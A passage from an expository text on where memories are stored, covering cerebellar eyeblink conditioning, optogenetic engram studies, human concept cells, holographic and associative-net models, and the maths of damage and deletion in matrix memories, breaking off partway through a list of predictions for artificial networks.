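Richard Thompson and his colleagues studied rabbits learning to blink at a tone. In the standard procedure, the tone lasts 350 milliseconds and a puff of air hits the eye during the last 100. After enough pairings, the rabbit closes its eye before the puff arrives. The puff makes even an untrained rabbit blink, so an experimenter can check whether an operation has abolished only the learned response or the ability to blink at all.

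Thompson and Krupa (1994), in *Organization of Memory Traces in the Mammalian Brain*, review more than a decade of this work. The critical spot lies in the interpositus nucleus, a cluster of neurons deep in the cerebellum. Destroying it on one side abolished the learned blink in the eye on that side but left the reflex blink intact, and the rabbit could still learn with the other eye. Some rabbits had periodic retraining for up to eight months but never recovered the learned blink. Incomplete lesions made learned blinks weaker, rarer and later, so even in this tiny area the loss could be partial.

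A lesion could abolish the blink either by destroying the memory or by cutting the route from the memory to the eyelid. To distinguish these possibilities, the experimenters trained new rabbits while a drug or cooling kept one part of the circuit inactive. They then let that part recover and tested what the rabbits had learned.

| Part inactive during training | Learned blinks during training | Learned blinks after recovery |
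|---|---|---|
| Motor nuclei, which drive the eyelid muscles | None | Fully developed at once |
| Red nucleus, which relays output from the cerebellum | None | Fully developed at once |
| Output fibres below the interpositus nucleus | None | Fully developed at once |
| Interpositus nucleus and the cerebellar cortex above it | None | None until the rabbits learned from scratch |

The learned blink was missing during training in all four cases. Inactivating the motor nuclei also abolished the reflex blink, but a lesion experiment could not have told the other three cases apart. The rabbits failed to learn only in the last case, so the region inactivated in that case must either store the memory or supply something that the store needs. Since the rabbits learned normally with the later stages inactive, Thompson and Krupa concluded that the memory is stored in the region itself, which takes up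 about 2% of the cerebellum's volume. They acknowledged an unlikely alternative, that some output fibres escaped the drug and led to a store elsewhere.

Welsh and Harvey argued that the lesions had impaired performance, not memory. They suggested that a tone might trigger blinking more weakly than a puff of air, so general damage to blinking would show up first in the learned response. In reply, another team weakened the puff until the reflex blink matched the learned one in size and frequency. The lesion still abolished the learned blink but did not affect the matched reflex.

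The dispute has continued since this reply. López-Ramos, Houdek and colleagues (2018), in *Timing correlations between cerebellar interpositus neuronal firing and classically conditioned eyelid responses*, still listed two interpretations: that the cerebellum stores the habit, or that it mainly helps to perform it. A review from 2024, *The Role of Cerebellar Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability, Synaptic Plasticity, and Perineuronal Nets*, calls the storage view "not universally accepted". The inactivation experiments favour storage, because inactivating a region that only helped with performance should not have prevented learning.

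Lesions of the cerebral cortex, however large, would probably have left this habit intact. Trained rabbits kept it even after surgeons cut through the brainstem and disconnected the cerebrum, as long as the cut spared the red nucleus. This fits a possibility Lashley had left open, that the paths he could not find in the cortex ran through lower centres.

A "localised" trace here still involves many thousands of neurons. *Localization of Memory Traces*, an encyclopedia entry by Thompson and Krupa, notes that the cerebellar cortex appears to contain further storage sites. A small change to the task also makes other regions necessary. In *Trace Eyeblink Conditioning in Mice*, Siegel, Taylor and colleagues (2015) left a gap of 250 milliseconds between the signal and the event it predicted. The mice then needed the amygdala and part of the prefrontal cortex as well as the cerebellum.

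### Tagging cells that were active during learning

A different approach is to label the neurons that are active while an animal learns. Neurons that have recently been active switch on a gene called *c-fos*. Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, altered mice so that neurons switching on *c-fos* also produced a light-sensitive protein. Blue light from an implanted optical fibre could then make those neurons fire. A drug in the food blocked the labelling, and the experimenters withdrew it only around the time of training. They worked in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus where any one place activates just 2–4% of the main type of cell.

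The mice first got used to box A, where the light had almost no effect on them. They then heard a tone and received a shock in box B, and went back to box A. Mice freeze when frightened, and with the light on, the 12 trained mice now froze for about 15% of the time in box A, where they had never received a shock. Shortening the labelling period, which reduced the number of irrelevant cells labelled, raised this to about 25%, and lighting both sides of the brain raised it to about 35%. Mice that return to the place where they received a shock typically freeze for about 60% of the time, so the artificial recall was weaker than natural recall.

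Liu and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Twelve mice that had a similar number of labelled cells but had received no shock did not freeze under the light. Neither did 12 shocked mice whose labelled cells lacked the light-sensitive protein. In another five mice, the experimenters labelled the cells active in box C, then gave the shock in box B with labelling blocked. These mice had a fear memory, but lighting the cells for box C did not bring it back. The sets of cells for the two boxes overlapped no more than chance would predict, so the same piece of tissue contained separate sets of cells for separate places. In 1930 Lashley had considered whether scattered specialised neurons could explain his results, but he preferred the idea that there were none. The evidence now favours scattered specialised neurons, at least in the dentate gyrus.

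These experiments show that activating the labelled cells is enough to evoke the memory while the rest of the brain is working. Liu and colleagues pointed out that recall might not need these cells, because CA1, a later stage of the hippocampus, also receives a direct input that bypasses the dentate gyrus. Testing this requires silencing the cells. The review *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (2026) reports that Denny and colleagues used light to inhibit labelled dentate cells during recall, and the mice showed less fear. It also reports that Ramirez and colleagues created false memories by reactivating labelled cells. As *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* explains, the experimenter presents something new while the light reactivates an old memory, and the animal associates the two. This worked with cells in the dentate gyrus but not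 in CA1, so labelled cells in different places are not interchangeable.

Activating labelled cells can bring back a memory that the animal no longer recalls. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, mice received shocks when they were 17 days old and had forgotten them by adulthood. On day 63, shining light on the cells labelled in infancy made the mice freeze again. An experimenter who judges only by behaviour, as Lashley had to, cannot distinguish a destroyed memory from one that the animal can no longer recall.

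Recent work has begun to divide these sets of cells into parts. *Deconstruction of a memory engram reveals distinct ensembles recruited at learning* (2026) distinguishes "shock" cells from "freezing" cells in CA1. The two groups lie close together but do not overlap, and the experimenters found each group to be both necessary and sufficient for recall. Each can be sufficient without making the other unnecessary, because freezing is a matter of degree. Activating either group could increase it, and silencing either could reduce it. However, fear continued after the light went off only when the experimenters had activated the freezing cells.

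### One memory across many regions

In *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed*, Roy, Park and colleagues (2022) searched 247 brain regions, whereas Liu and colleagues had chosen one in advance. They labelled active cells in 7 mice that stayed in their home cages, 10 that received shocks in a box and 9 that returned to the box a day later. They then made the brains transparent and used a program to count the labelled cells.

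In 117 regions, both training and recall activated significantly more cells than staying in the home cage did. Roy and colleagues ranked these regions with an "engram index", which divides the rise in active cells during training by the difference between training and recall. A region scores highly if training and recall both activate many cells, in similar numbers. Those could be different cells, so in a second experiment they labelled the cells active during training in 9 mice and stained those active during recall three days later. The two sets overlapped more than expected by chance in 88 regions. The two analyses agreed for about 60% of the regions.

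They then tested 12 regions with light, using 11 mice with light-sensitive cells and 11 controls for each. Light evoked the memory in CA1, in the basolateral amygdala and in seven regions that nobody had previously shown to hold such a memory, including parts of the thalamus, hypothalamus and brainstem. It did not evoke the memory in two sensory areas of the cortex that had passed neither of the earlier analyses, or in a part of the thalamus that had passed only the first. In CA1, light evoked the memory at 4 flashes a second but not at 20, so testing only the faster rate would have wrongly ruled that region out.

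When Roy and colleagues labelled random cells in the regions where light had evoked the memory, light on those cells did not cause freezing. This counts against equipotentiality among neurons, because light on cells in the same region evoked the memory only when the labelled set was the one that had been active during training.

The light tests confirmed nine regions, not 117, and Roy and colleagues had picked the seven new ones because they scored well. The tests also do not show that there are nine copies of the memory. Activating the labelled cells in CA1 raised activity in the amygdala and several other regions, so light in one region may activate the others in turn. When Roy and colleagues inhibited the labelled cells in either CA1 or the amygdala, the mice froze less in the box where they had received the shock, so the remaining regions could not fully replace either one.

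Roy and colleagues also activated several regions at once, using a drug that excites labelled cells. Activating CA1 and the amygdala together produced more freezing than activating CA1 alone. Adding part of the thalamus increased freezing further, to about the level seen in natural recall, but adding a fourth region did not increase it any more. This suggests that the regions' contributions add up until the response reaches a ceiling, much like those of several network units that together represent a concept.

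Most of this research studies learned fear. *Sparse memory ensembles set brain-wide network states to sustain learned associations* (2025) used a task closer to Lashley's mazes. Mice learned to find an occasional reward in a T-shaped maze, and the experimenters labelled the cells that were active once performance had peaked. These cells were sparse and spread across the brain. The experimenters then removed the reward and used a drug to reactivate the labelled cells, which helped to sustain the habit. In mice without the protein that responds to the drug, the habit faded over the usual two days. If the cells that serve a maze habit are this widely scattered, we would expect to find, as Lashley did, that no one part of the cortex holds it.

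### Neurons that respond to one person

*How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* (2021) traces the idea that a single neuron can represent a person to the 1960s, when Jerome Lettvin imagined a cell that responds to the sight of one's grandmother and Jerzy Konorski proposed similar "gnostic" cells. The best evidence for such cells comes from patients with epilepsy who have electrodes in their brains to help doctors find where their seizures begin.

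Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from the hippocampus and nearby areas in eight such patients. They picked up 993 signals, 343 from single neurons and the rest from small groups of neurons that they could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded to varied pictures of the same person, animal, building or object. One neuron responded to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself, but not significantly to any of the other 80 pictures, including those of her with Brad Pitt. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. A small group of neurons responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had mistaken the temple for the Opera House, so the response seems to have depended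 on what the patient believed the picture showed.

*An extension of the localist representation theory* (2013) presents neurons of this kind, now usually called concept cells, as evidence that the brain uses grandmother cells widely. One of its examples fired in response to pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name. It also fired, less strongly, in response to Whoopi Goldberg. The Aniston neuron also responded to her *Friends* co-star Lisa Kudrow, according to the 2021 review.

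A neuron that fires selectively for a concept is not necessarily the only one that does. Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded about 47 signals in a typical session. If exactly one neuron in a region of a million responded to Jennifer Aniston, the chance of including it among those 47 would be about 1 in 21,000. Finding such a neuron in a half-hour session therefore suggests that many others respond to her too. The neuron may also respond to people or things that the patients weren't shown, since a typical session included pictures of only about 14. Eight of the 51 signals responded to two of the people or things shown. Quian Quiroga and colleagues cited this overlap and the small number of pictures they could show as reasons not to conclude that one neuron codes for one person.

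Larger recordings have the same limitation. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (2026) describes 314 signals that each responded to exactly one of the pictures shown. Of these signals, 86 also responded to the matching written name. The researchers note that any of the silent neurons might have been identified as a concept cell if the pictures had included the right concept.

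A concept cell may not be needed for recognition either. Quian Quiroga and colleagues note that people who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of the brain can generally still perceive images normally. They suggest that concept cells help to turn what a person sees into lasting memories. This evidence is indirect, because a person can perceive a face without knowing whose it is, and nobody has tested recognition after removing the Aniston neuron. But *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (2014) gives a reason to expect that removing it would change little. It proposes that a group of cells represents each concept. A picture activates some of the group and a name activates others, and these activate the rest. If one cell died, the others could presumably still activate one another.

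### Which of Lashley's conclusions survived

*Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* lists two conclusions from 1950 that it says had become firmly established among memory researchers: that memories are distributed within functional areas of the cortex, and that memory traces are not isolated cortical connections between inputs and outputs.

The second claim has held up better. The fear memory involves a network of connected regions, many of them outside the cortex, and the learned blink does not need the cerebral cortex. The claim's restriction to the cortex matters, though, because the blink circuit looks rather like the definite path from sense organ to muscle that Lashley argued against.

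The first conclusion is only partly right. Memories can be distributed, but the fear memory extends far beyond any one functional area, while the essential store for the blink seems to occupy a small part of the cerebellum. Lashley's earlier suggestion that memory does not need specialised neurons has the least support. Donald Hebb's 1949 compromise fits the later evidence well. As *Localization of Memory Traces* describes it, a trace can involve several areas of the brain and still depend on specific connections within them.

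A memory can therefore depend on an identifiable set of cells even though no region contains the whole set. Suppose that an animal's memory of one box depends on 3% of the cells in an area, scattered evenly. Destroying a tenth of the area removes only a tenth of those cells, and a tenth of the cells for every other memory there. Silencing the cells that were active when the animal was in the box disables the whole set but affects only 3% of the cells in the area. If the memory of another box depends on an independently chosen 3%, it loses only about 3% of its cells. In real brains, according to *Genetic Mechanisms of Experience-Dependent Neuronal Plasticity* (2025), memories stored diffusely in the cortex resist local damage, yet inhibiting a labelled set of cells can prevent the expression of some memories.

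Finding cells by their activity also has limits. The experimenter has to label the cells at the right moment, and a set that is correct one day may later be wrong. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* (2026) describes evidence of "representational drift", in which the neurons that make up a trace change over time while the memory remains intact.

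## Holographic and matrix models of distributed memory

A memory can survive local damage if the cells that serve it are scattered. It can also survive if each part of the store holds a little of every memory. Lashley had no working example of such a store, but other researchers later described several. The simplest let us calculate what damage should do.

### How a hologram stores a scene

In an ordinary photograph, a lens sends the light from each point of the scene to one point on the film, so a scratch removes one part of the picture. In holography, which Dennis Gabor invented in 1948, light from each point of the scene spreads across a photographic plate. *Models of Distributed Associative Memory* (Willshaw, 1971) describes the usual arrangement, in which a half-silvered mirror splits a laser beam in two. One beam lights the object, which scatters light over the plate, and the other,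 the reference beam, goes straight to the plate. The plate records their interference pattern, which is bright where the crests of the two waves arrive together and dark where a crest meets a trough.

Let *A* be the object's wave at one point of the plate and *B* the reference wave. Each is a complex number that gives the wave's strength and its phase, meaning how far through its cycle it is. The brightness at that point is

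$$|A+B|^2 = |A|^2 + |B|^2 + AB^* + A^*B$$

where the star reverses the sign of the phase. The experimenter develops the plate so that it lets light through in proportion to this brightness, then takes the object away and shines the reference beam through the plate. The light that comes out is

$$B\,|A+B|^2 = (|A|^2+|B|^2)\,B + |B|^2 A + A^*B^2$$

The middle term is the object's wave *A* multiplied by the intensity of the reference beam, which is about the same all over the plate, so anyone looking through the plate sees the object. The other two terms are a dimmed reference beam and a by-product that adds some noise.

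A fragment of the plate reproduces the whole scene because every point on the object scatters light to every part of the plate. The image is less detailed because separating nearby points requires a wide stretch of the pattern. Suppose two neighbouring points produce patterns with 100 and 101 stripes across the full plate. The patterns differ by a whole stripe, which is enough to separate the points. Across a fragment a tenth as wide, they have 10 and 10.1 stripes, and the two points blur into one.

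Light scattered from a second object can replace the reference beam. Light from either object then recreates the image of the other, and one plate can store many such pairs from separate exposures. Longuet-Higgins, Willshaw and Buneman (1970) explain in *Theories of associative recall* that this makes the hologram an associative memory. They add that each additional pair makes all the images less clear, and that the cue object must be exactly where it was during recording.

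### From Lashley's waves to the holographic hypothesis

The idea that the brain stores memories as interference patterns is older than holography. The neuropsychologist Karl Pribram recounts its history in a handbook chapter, *Nonlocality and Localization in the Primate Forebrain* (1983). In 1906 Goldscheider suggested that sensory input might set off waves in the cortex whose resonances form perceptions and memories. Lashley adopted this view in 1942 as an alternative to assigning each memory to one neuron or group of neurons. According to Pribram, Lashley was never satisfied with it, because he could not see what would produce such waves in brain tissue or how they would give rise to a memory. Willshaw adds another objection: if a memory consisted of continuing vibrations, a severe epileptic seizure or deep cooling of the brain should erase it, but neither does.

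A hologram avoids this last objection because the plate keeps the pattern after the waves have gone. In 1956 R. L. Beurle proposed something similar for the brain. He suggested that two waves crossing a mass of neurons might leave lasting changes, from which either wave could later regenerate the other. Pieter van Heerden, a physicist who was studying how to store images in light-sensitive crystals, pointed out the resemblance in 1963. Willshaw thinks van Heerden was the first to compare distributed memory with a hologram. Van Heerden also saw that the waves in such a brain would have to keep exactly in step over large distances, so he proposed calibrating pulses to correct any drift.

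Pribram took up the comparison in 1966 and brought it to a wide readership in a *Scientific American* article, *The Neurophysiology of Remembering* (1969). According to its summary, experiments on monkeys had identified the brain areas involved in recalling various tasks, and memories might take the form of interference patterns like those in holograms. Pribram therefore did not think a memory had to be spread over the whole brain.

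In 1968 Christopher Longuet-Higgins described the holophone, a version of the hologram for sounds and other signals that unfold in time. Each filter in a bank passes a narrow band of frequencies to its own amplifier. To record a signal, the device turns up each amplifier in proportion to the energy its filter passed. Playing part of the signal back into the device later produces the part that followed, along with some noise. Longuet-Higgins and colleagues wrote that damage to the holophone "affects all the stored signals a little", rather than removing any one of them.

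The noise was a serious problem. Willshaw calculated the signal-to-noise ratio in the recalled part, defined as the square of the average signal divided by the variance of the noise. This ratio equals the length of the cue divided by the total length of all the stored signals, so it can never exceed 1. A computer simulation by Willshaw and Longuet-Higgins agreed with this. They stored a single signal of 801 random values and used the first 400 as the cue. The ratio was 0.51, which means the noise was about twice as strong as the signal even though the cue was half of the only memory in the store.

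### What Pribram claimed and what evidence was missing

By 1983 Pribram thought some people had taken the holographic hypothesis further than the evidence warranted. He said it was not a general theory of how the brain works and explained little about how the brain puts actions in order, which he thought models based on computer programs explained better. His main model was Gabor's mathematics rather than the optical hologram. In that mathematics, a store keeps a transform of an image, such as the strengths and phases of its component waves, and reconstructs the image from it. Medical scanners use the same mathematics without a laser.

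Pribram also denied that the holographic hypothesis conflicted with localisation, because he held that the brain's systems are localised and that the connections between them determine what each one encodes. The hypothesis concerns only the connections within a system, which determine how it encodes things. Even within a system, he thought the evidence fitted many small patches, each with its own transform, better than one hologram spread throughout.

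He did claim that the hypothesis accounted for the apparent distribution of memory, its vast capacity, the ability of the senses to form images, and some features of associative recall. He accepted that other models might account for these too. The hypothesis is therefore hard to test with lesions, because a memory that survives a lesion would fit any of those models.

Lashley and others had tested a rival theory more directly. The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler had proposed that steady electric fields in the cortex take the shape of whatever the animal perceives. If so, distorting the fields should distort perception. Lashley and two colleagues laid gold foil on the surface of the cortex, Roger Sperry's group inserted strips of mica, and Pribram injected a cream that caused gross electrical abnormalities. According to Pribram, all the animals could still tell cues apart, although the cream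 made learning about five times slower.

Optical-style holography in the brain would require several things for which nobody had found evidence. Longuet-Higgins and colleagues mentioned "the embarrassing question whether the skull can contain anything corresponding to a laser", meaning a steady source of waves that stay in step. Willshaw noted that a holophone would require cells tuned stably to particular frequencies, which nobody had shown to exist. Willshaw also noted that some neurons respond non-linearly, so their output is not proportional to their input. This is a problem because waves in a hologram have to add without distorting one another.

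Some later theorists dropped the requirement for synchronised waves. In *Two Classes of Holographic Processes Realizable in the Neural Realm*, Cavanagh objected that earlier neural versions required every neuron to fire at a single frequency and fixed phase, although the brain uses changes in firing rate to signal properties such as the intensity of a stimulus. His own version uses average firing rates. Fixed connections bring two patterns of activity together at a set of neurons, and each neuron's responsiveness then changes according to their combined effect. This version keeps little that is specifically optical, and it needs a kind of lasting change in neurons that Cavanagh described as still unknown.

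Pribram's best evidence comes from experiments in which cells in the visual cortex responded to the width and spacing of stripes, which suggests that they break small patches of an image into component waves. That would be one step of holographic storage. The experiments do not show that the brain records the interference of two patterns, or that it can use one pattern to recover the other.

### A net of switches

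Brains might be able to get the advantages of holography without using it. In *Non-Holographic Associative Memory*, Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins (1969) asked how a brain could analyse incoming signals into their component frequencies accurately enough for holographic storage, and how it could improve on the hologram's poor signal-to-noise ratio. They proposed two simpler devices that store pairs of patterns and use a threshold to remove the noise.

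The correlograph needs only an ordinary lamp and black cards with pinholes. Suppose card A has two pinholes and card B has three. Light shining through both makes six spots on a screen, and the experimenter punches a hole at each spot to make a third card, C. Light then shines back through C and B, forming 18 rays. Six retrace their original paths and meet, three at a time, at the positions of the two holes in A. The other 12 land elsewhere and make dimmer spots, unless some of them happen to coincide. A detector that responds only where three or more rays meet recovers pattern A without the stray spots.

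Their associative net does the same with wires. Input lines cross output lines, with a switch at every crossing that is initially off. To store a pair of patterns, the net permanently turns on each switch where an active input line crosses an active output line. Recall starts when the input pattern is activated again. Each output line then counts the active input lines that reach it through "on" switches, and fires if the count equals the total number of active input lines. In a brain, the lines could be nerve fibres and the switches could be synapses, the junctions between neurons.

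The 1969 paper gives an example with eight input lines, eight output lines and four pairs of patterns:

| Active input lines | Active output lines |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4, 6, 7 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 1, 5, 7 |
| 2, 4, 6 | 2, 3, 6 |
| 1, 3, 7 | 3, 4, 8 |

Each pair uses nine switches. Four switches serve two pairs each, so 32 of the 64 are on. Three of the inputs recall exactly the right outputs. The input 1, 2, 3 also activates output line 3, because the third and fourth pairs together turned on all the switches that line needs. A shared store fails in this way as it fills up, when the traces of other memories combine to produce an association that was never stored.

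Van Heerden defended the hologram in 1970, in a letter that Willshaw reprints. He calculated that a hologram of a library of 300 books could locate a single line at once, with a signal-to-noise ratio at least half that of the best possible method. Willshaw and his co-authors replied that finding a known fragment is a different task from reconstructing a pattern from part of it, and that their criticism concerned reconstruction. Van Heerden also objected that the net could not recognise an image that had moved or changed size. Willshaw and his colleagues conceded that neither theory, as it stood, explained the flexibility of human perception.

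### How much the net holds and how it withstands damage

To find the net's capacity, suppose that it has *N* input lines and *N* output lines, and that each pattern activates *M* of them at random. After the net has stored *R* pairs, the fraction *p* of switches that are on is given by

$$1 - p = e^{-RM^2/N^2}$$

An output line that should stay silent fires by mistake only if all *M* of its relevant switches are on, which has a probability of $p^M$. Willshaw and his co-authors took the net to be full when this produces about one false output line per recall, or $Np^M = 1$. Combining the two equations gives the amount of information that the net stores per switch:

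$$\log_2 p \times \ln(1-p) \text{ bits}$$

This is largest, at 0.69 bits, when half the switches are on. An ordinary computer memory, in which every item has its own place, can store at most 1 bit per switch. Sharing the switches therefore reduces the capacity by less than a third, at least in an extremely large net. For a net with a million lines each way, Willshaw calculated 0.55 bits.

Beyond this limit, recall quickly gets much worse. Willshaw and Longuet-Higgins simulated a correlograph with 256 points, which should hold between two and three pairs of eight-point patterns. It recalled two pairs perfectly. With a third pair, some of the recalled patterns had one or two false points, and adding more pairs made the errors catastrophic.

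Willshaw then asked how many pairs a net with a million lines each way could hold and still work after random damage had turned off some of its "on" switches. He allowed about one missing line and one false line per recalled pattern, and chose the best pattern size and threshold for each amount of damage.

| "On" switches that survive | Active lines per pattern | Pairs the net can hold |
|---|---|---|
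| 100% | 17 | 2.0 billion |
| 95% | 27 | 560 million |
| 90% | 31 | 370 million |
| 75% | 43 | 160 million |
| 50% | 84 | 39 million |
| 40% | 111 | 21 million |

The net can work with 60% of its "on" switches gone, but only if it holds about a hundredth of what an undamaged net could. The table compares nets prepared for different amounts of damage, so it does not show one net getting gradually worse. In a net filled to the undamaged limit, an output line fires only if all 17 switches are on, so after a 5% loss a correct line has only a 42% chance (0.95¹⁷) of firing. Lowering the threshold to 16 would make 79% of the correct lines fire, but about 13 false ones would fire too. Spreading memories over shared parts therefore protects them only if the net also has unused capacity.

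Damage to the switches also has a different effect from damage to the cue. Willshaw and Longuet-Higgins at first treated the two as equivalent, but Willshaw corrected this in his thesis. If an input line fails, every correct output line loses exactly one count, so lowering the threshold by one compensates. If switches fail at random, some correct output lines lose several counts and others lose none, so no single threshold works for all of them.

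The best biological candidate for such a net is in the cerebellum, the structure that stores the rabbit's learned blink. In 1969 David Marr proposed that each Purkinje cell, the output cell of the cerebellar cortex, acts as one output line, and that the roughly 200,000 fibres passing through its branches act as input lines. He calculated that one cell could learn to respond to about 200 situations with an error rate of no more than 1%. Willshaw pointed out that nobody had yet verified the central assumption, that learning can change the synapses between these fibres and the cell. If Marr was right, the cerebellum would fit the arrangement Pribram had in mind, with memories distributed within a localized structure.

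### The matrix memory

If each crossing holds a number instead of an on-off switch, the contributions of different memories can add up. In *Correlation Matrix Memories*, Kohonen (1972) analysed such a store, in which each output unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, as in a layer of an artificial neural network.

To store a pair, the memory multiplies every value in the output pattern by every value in the input pattern. The resulting table of products, called an outer product, has one entry for each weight. The memory adds this table to the weights it already has. Take an invented example with four input units, two output units and two pairs:

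- Pair 1: the input (1, 1, 1, 1) should give the output (1, −1).
- Pair 2: the input (1, 1, −1, −1) should give the output (1, 1).

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1: from pair 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output 1: from pair 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Output 1: stored weight** | **2** | **2** | **0** | **0** |
| Output 2: from pair 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Output 2: from pair 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
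| **Output 2: stored weight** | **0** | **0** | **−2** | **−2** |

The memory holds only the rows in bold. When it receives the first input, output 1 is 2 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 4 and output 2 is 0 + 0 − 2 − 2 = −4, which match the signs of the stored output (1, −1). The second input gives 4 and 4, which is also correct. No one can tell from a single weight which pair it belongs to, and the four zeros are where the two pairs cancel.

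Recall is perfect here because the two input patterns are orthogonal: multiplying them value by value and adding up the products gives 0. Random patterns are only approximately orthogonal, so each one brings back faint traces of the others. To see how much this matters, suppose that the memory stores *P* pairs, that each input pattern *q* consists of *N* random values of 1 or −1, and that each output pattern *x* also consists of random values of 1 or −1. The weight from input unit *j* to output unit *i* is

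$$W_{ij} = \sum_{\mu=1}^{P} x_i^{\mu} q_j^{\mu}$$

where μ numbers the pairs. When the memory receives the input pattern of pair ν, output unit *i* computes

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} W_{ij}\, q_j^{\nu} = N x_i^{\nu} + \sum_{\mu \neq \nu} x_i^{\mu} \left( \sum_{j=1}^{N} q_j^{\mu} q_j^{\nu} \right)$$

The first term on the right is the signal: the correct value, multiplied by *N* because every input unit contributes to it once. The rest is crosstalk from the other pairs. It is a sum of (*P* − 1)*N* random terms, each 1 or −1, so it averages zero and has a typical size of $\sqrt{(P-1)N}$. Dividing the signal by this gives

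$$\frac{N}{\sqrt{(P-1)N}} = \sqrt{\frac{N}{P-1}}$$

Willshaw reached an equivalent result for a device he called the off-diagonal holophone. He compared the squares of signal and noise, so his formula has no square root, and his *N* is the number of values in the cue, which can be smaller than the number in the full pattern.

### What damage does to the matrix memory

Switching off an input unit removes one term from the signal and one from each pair's crosstalk, so the formula still holds with *N* as the number of remaining input units. A memory with 1,000 input units and 51 pairs has a signal-to-noise ratio of √(1000/50), or 4.47, when intact. An output unit has the wrong sign only if the crosstalk opposes the signal and is larger. Since the crosstalk closely follows a bell curve, the ratio determines how often this happens. The table also gives error rates for memories that hold 11 and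 201 pairs.

| Input units removed | Ratio with 51 pairs | Wrong outputs per 1,000 with 11 pairs | With 51 pairs | With 201 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.47 | below 0.001 | 0.004 | 13 |
| 1 | 4.47 | below 0.001 | 0.004 | 13 |
| 500 | 3.16 | below 0.001 | 0.8 | 57 |
| 800 | 2.00 | 0.004 | 23 | 159 |

With 51 pairs, removing one unit lowers the ratio from 4.472 to 4.470 and raises the number of wrong outputs from about 3.87 to 3.91 per million. An experimenter who removed the units one at a time, restoring each before testing the next, would find that each of the 1,000 hardly matters, even though the memory depends entirely on them. Fewer than one output in 1,000 is wrong when half the units are gone, and 2.3% are wrong when 80% are gone.

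With 51 pairs, the errors nearly triple each time the memory loses another 10% of its input units, at least for the first 30%. With 72 pairs they roughly double, which is the rate that Lashley and Wiley found for rats learning a maze. This shows that a distributed memory can produce a curve like theirs, and that the curve doesn't require the loss of particular structures. It doesn't show that a rat's cortex is a matrix memory, because a different number of pairs would give a different rate, and wrong outputs and wrong turns are different kinds of error. The rats also learned the maze after the operation, whereas this memory loses units after it has stored everything.

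Cutting connections at random has much the same effect as removing units. If half the weights are cut, each output unit keeps about 500 of its 1,000 connections, and the ratio again falls to about 3.16. Kohonen showed that a matrix memory can work even if most of its connections are missing from the start. For a single stored pattern of 1s and −1s, about 100 random connections per output are enough to keep the variation in the recalled values to 10%, regardless of the number of input units. He also simulated a memory for pictures of 140 points, using 4,000 random connections instead of the 19,600 in a full matrix. It stored two pictures, and cues resembling either one brought back most of that picture.

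### Deleting one memory and sparing the rest

So far, the matrix memory looks like a store in which nobody could find anything. No unit holds a particular pair, no weight belongs to one pair, and removing units damages all the pairs together. Yet deleting one pair is easy. The weights are a sum of outer products, so we can subtract one of them:

$$W_{ij}^{\text{new}} = W_{ij} - x_i^{\nu} q_j^{\nu}$$

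The resulting weights are exactly those the memory would have had if it had never stored pair ν. In the example with four input units, subtracting the rows for pair 1 leaves only the rows for pair 2. The first input then gives 0 and 0, while the second still gives 4 and 4.

In the memory with 51 pairs, the deleted pair's input produces only crosstalk, so about half of the output signs are wrong, as with guessing. The other 50 pairs are recalled slightly more accurately because each has one fewer source of crosstalk, which raises their ratio from 4.47 to 4.52. If there are 1,000 output units, the deletion changes all one million weights by 1 each, while a typical weight has a size of about 7. Researchers now use changes of this form, called rank-one changes, to edit facts in language models.

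It is also possible to leave the weights alone and remove something from the activations. The input pattern of pair ν is a direction across the input units. For any input *q*, we can measure how much of this direction it contains and subtract that part:

$$q^{\text{new}} = q - \frac{q \cdot q^{\nu}}{N}\, q^{\nu}$$

where the dot means multiplying the two patterns value by value and adding up the products. The input of pair ν becomes zero, so that pair is lost completely. Every other pair loses, on average, one thousandth of its signal. Switching off a single unit also costs every pair one thousandth of its signal, but it deletes none of them. Both operations remove one dimension out of 1,000. They differ in whether that dimension lines up with a memory.

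A memory spread over many units can therefore still be located, but its location is a pattern across the units or the weights. The difficulty is that the experimenter has to know this pattern. Suppose someone tries to delete pair ν using the right output pattern but an input pattern with 10% of its signs wrong. The subtraction cancels only 80% of the signal. When the memory receives the true input, about 81% of the output signs are still correct, compared with 50% after an exact deletion.

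Deletion also depends on contributions adding. In the net of switches, an "on" switch does not record how many pairs turned it on. If we tried to delete the first pair in the eight-line example by turning off its nine switches, we would turn off four that also serve other pairs. Each of the three remaining pairs would then lose one of its three output lines: line 7 for the second pair, line 6 for the third and line 4 for the fourth. So two distributed stores can both withstand damage but differ in whether we can remove one memory without damaging the others.

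### Four predictions for artificial networks

If a trained network stores concepts the way a matrix memory stores pairs, experiments on it should give four results. These predictions follow from the algebra above; Willshaw and Kohonen made no such predictions about trained networks.

1. **Removing one unit harms every item slightly.** With 1,000 input units, each item loses a thousandth of its signal. That is too little to change most answers, so an experimenter needs to measure the strength of the output. A local code predicts instead that removing the right unit destroys one item and spares the rest. If each item used its own small set of scattered units, removing one unit would weaken a few items and leave most untouched.

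2. **The amount removed matters more than the place.** Any 500 input units are as good as any other 500, because random patterns use all of them equally. Trained networks may not. A unit whose activations were ten times as large as those of the others would contribute a hundred times as much to the signal, since its activation counts once in storage and once in recall. Nor does the prediction apply to output units, because removing one always loses the same position in every output pattern. As with Lashley's rats, scattered specialised units would give the same result.

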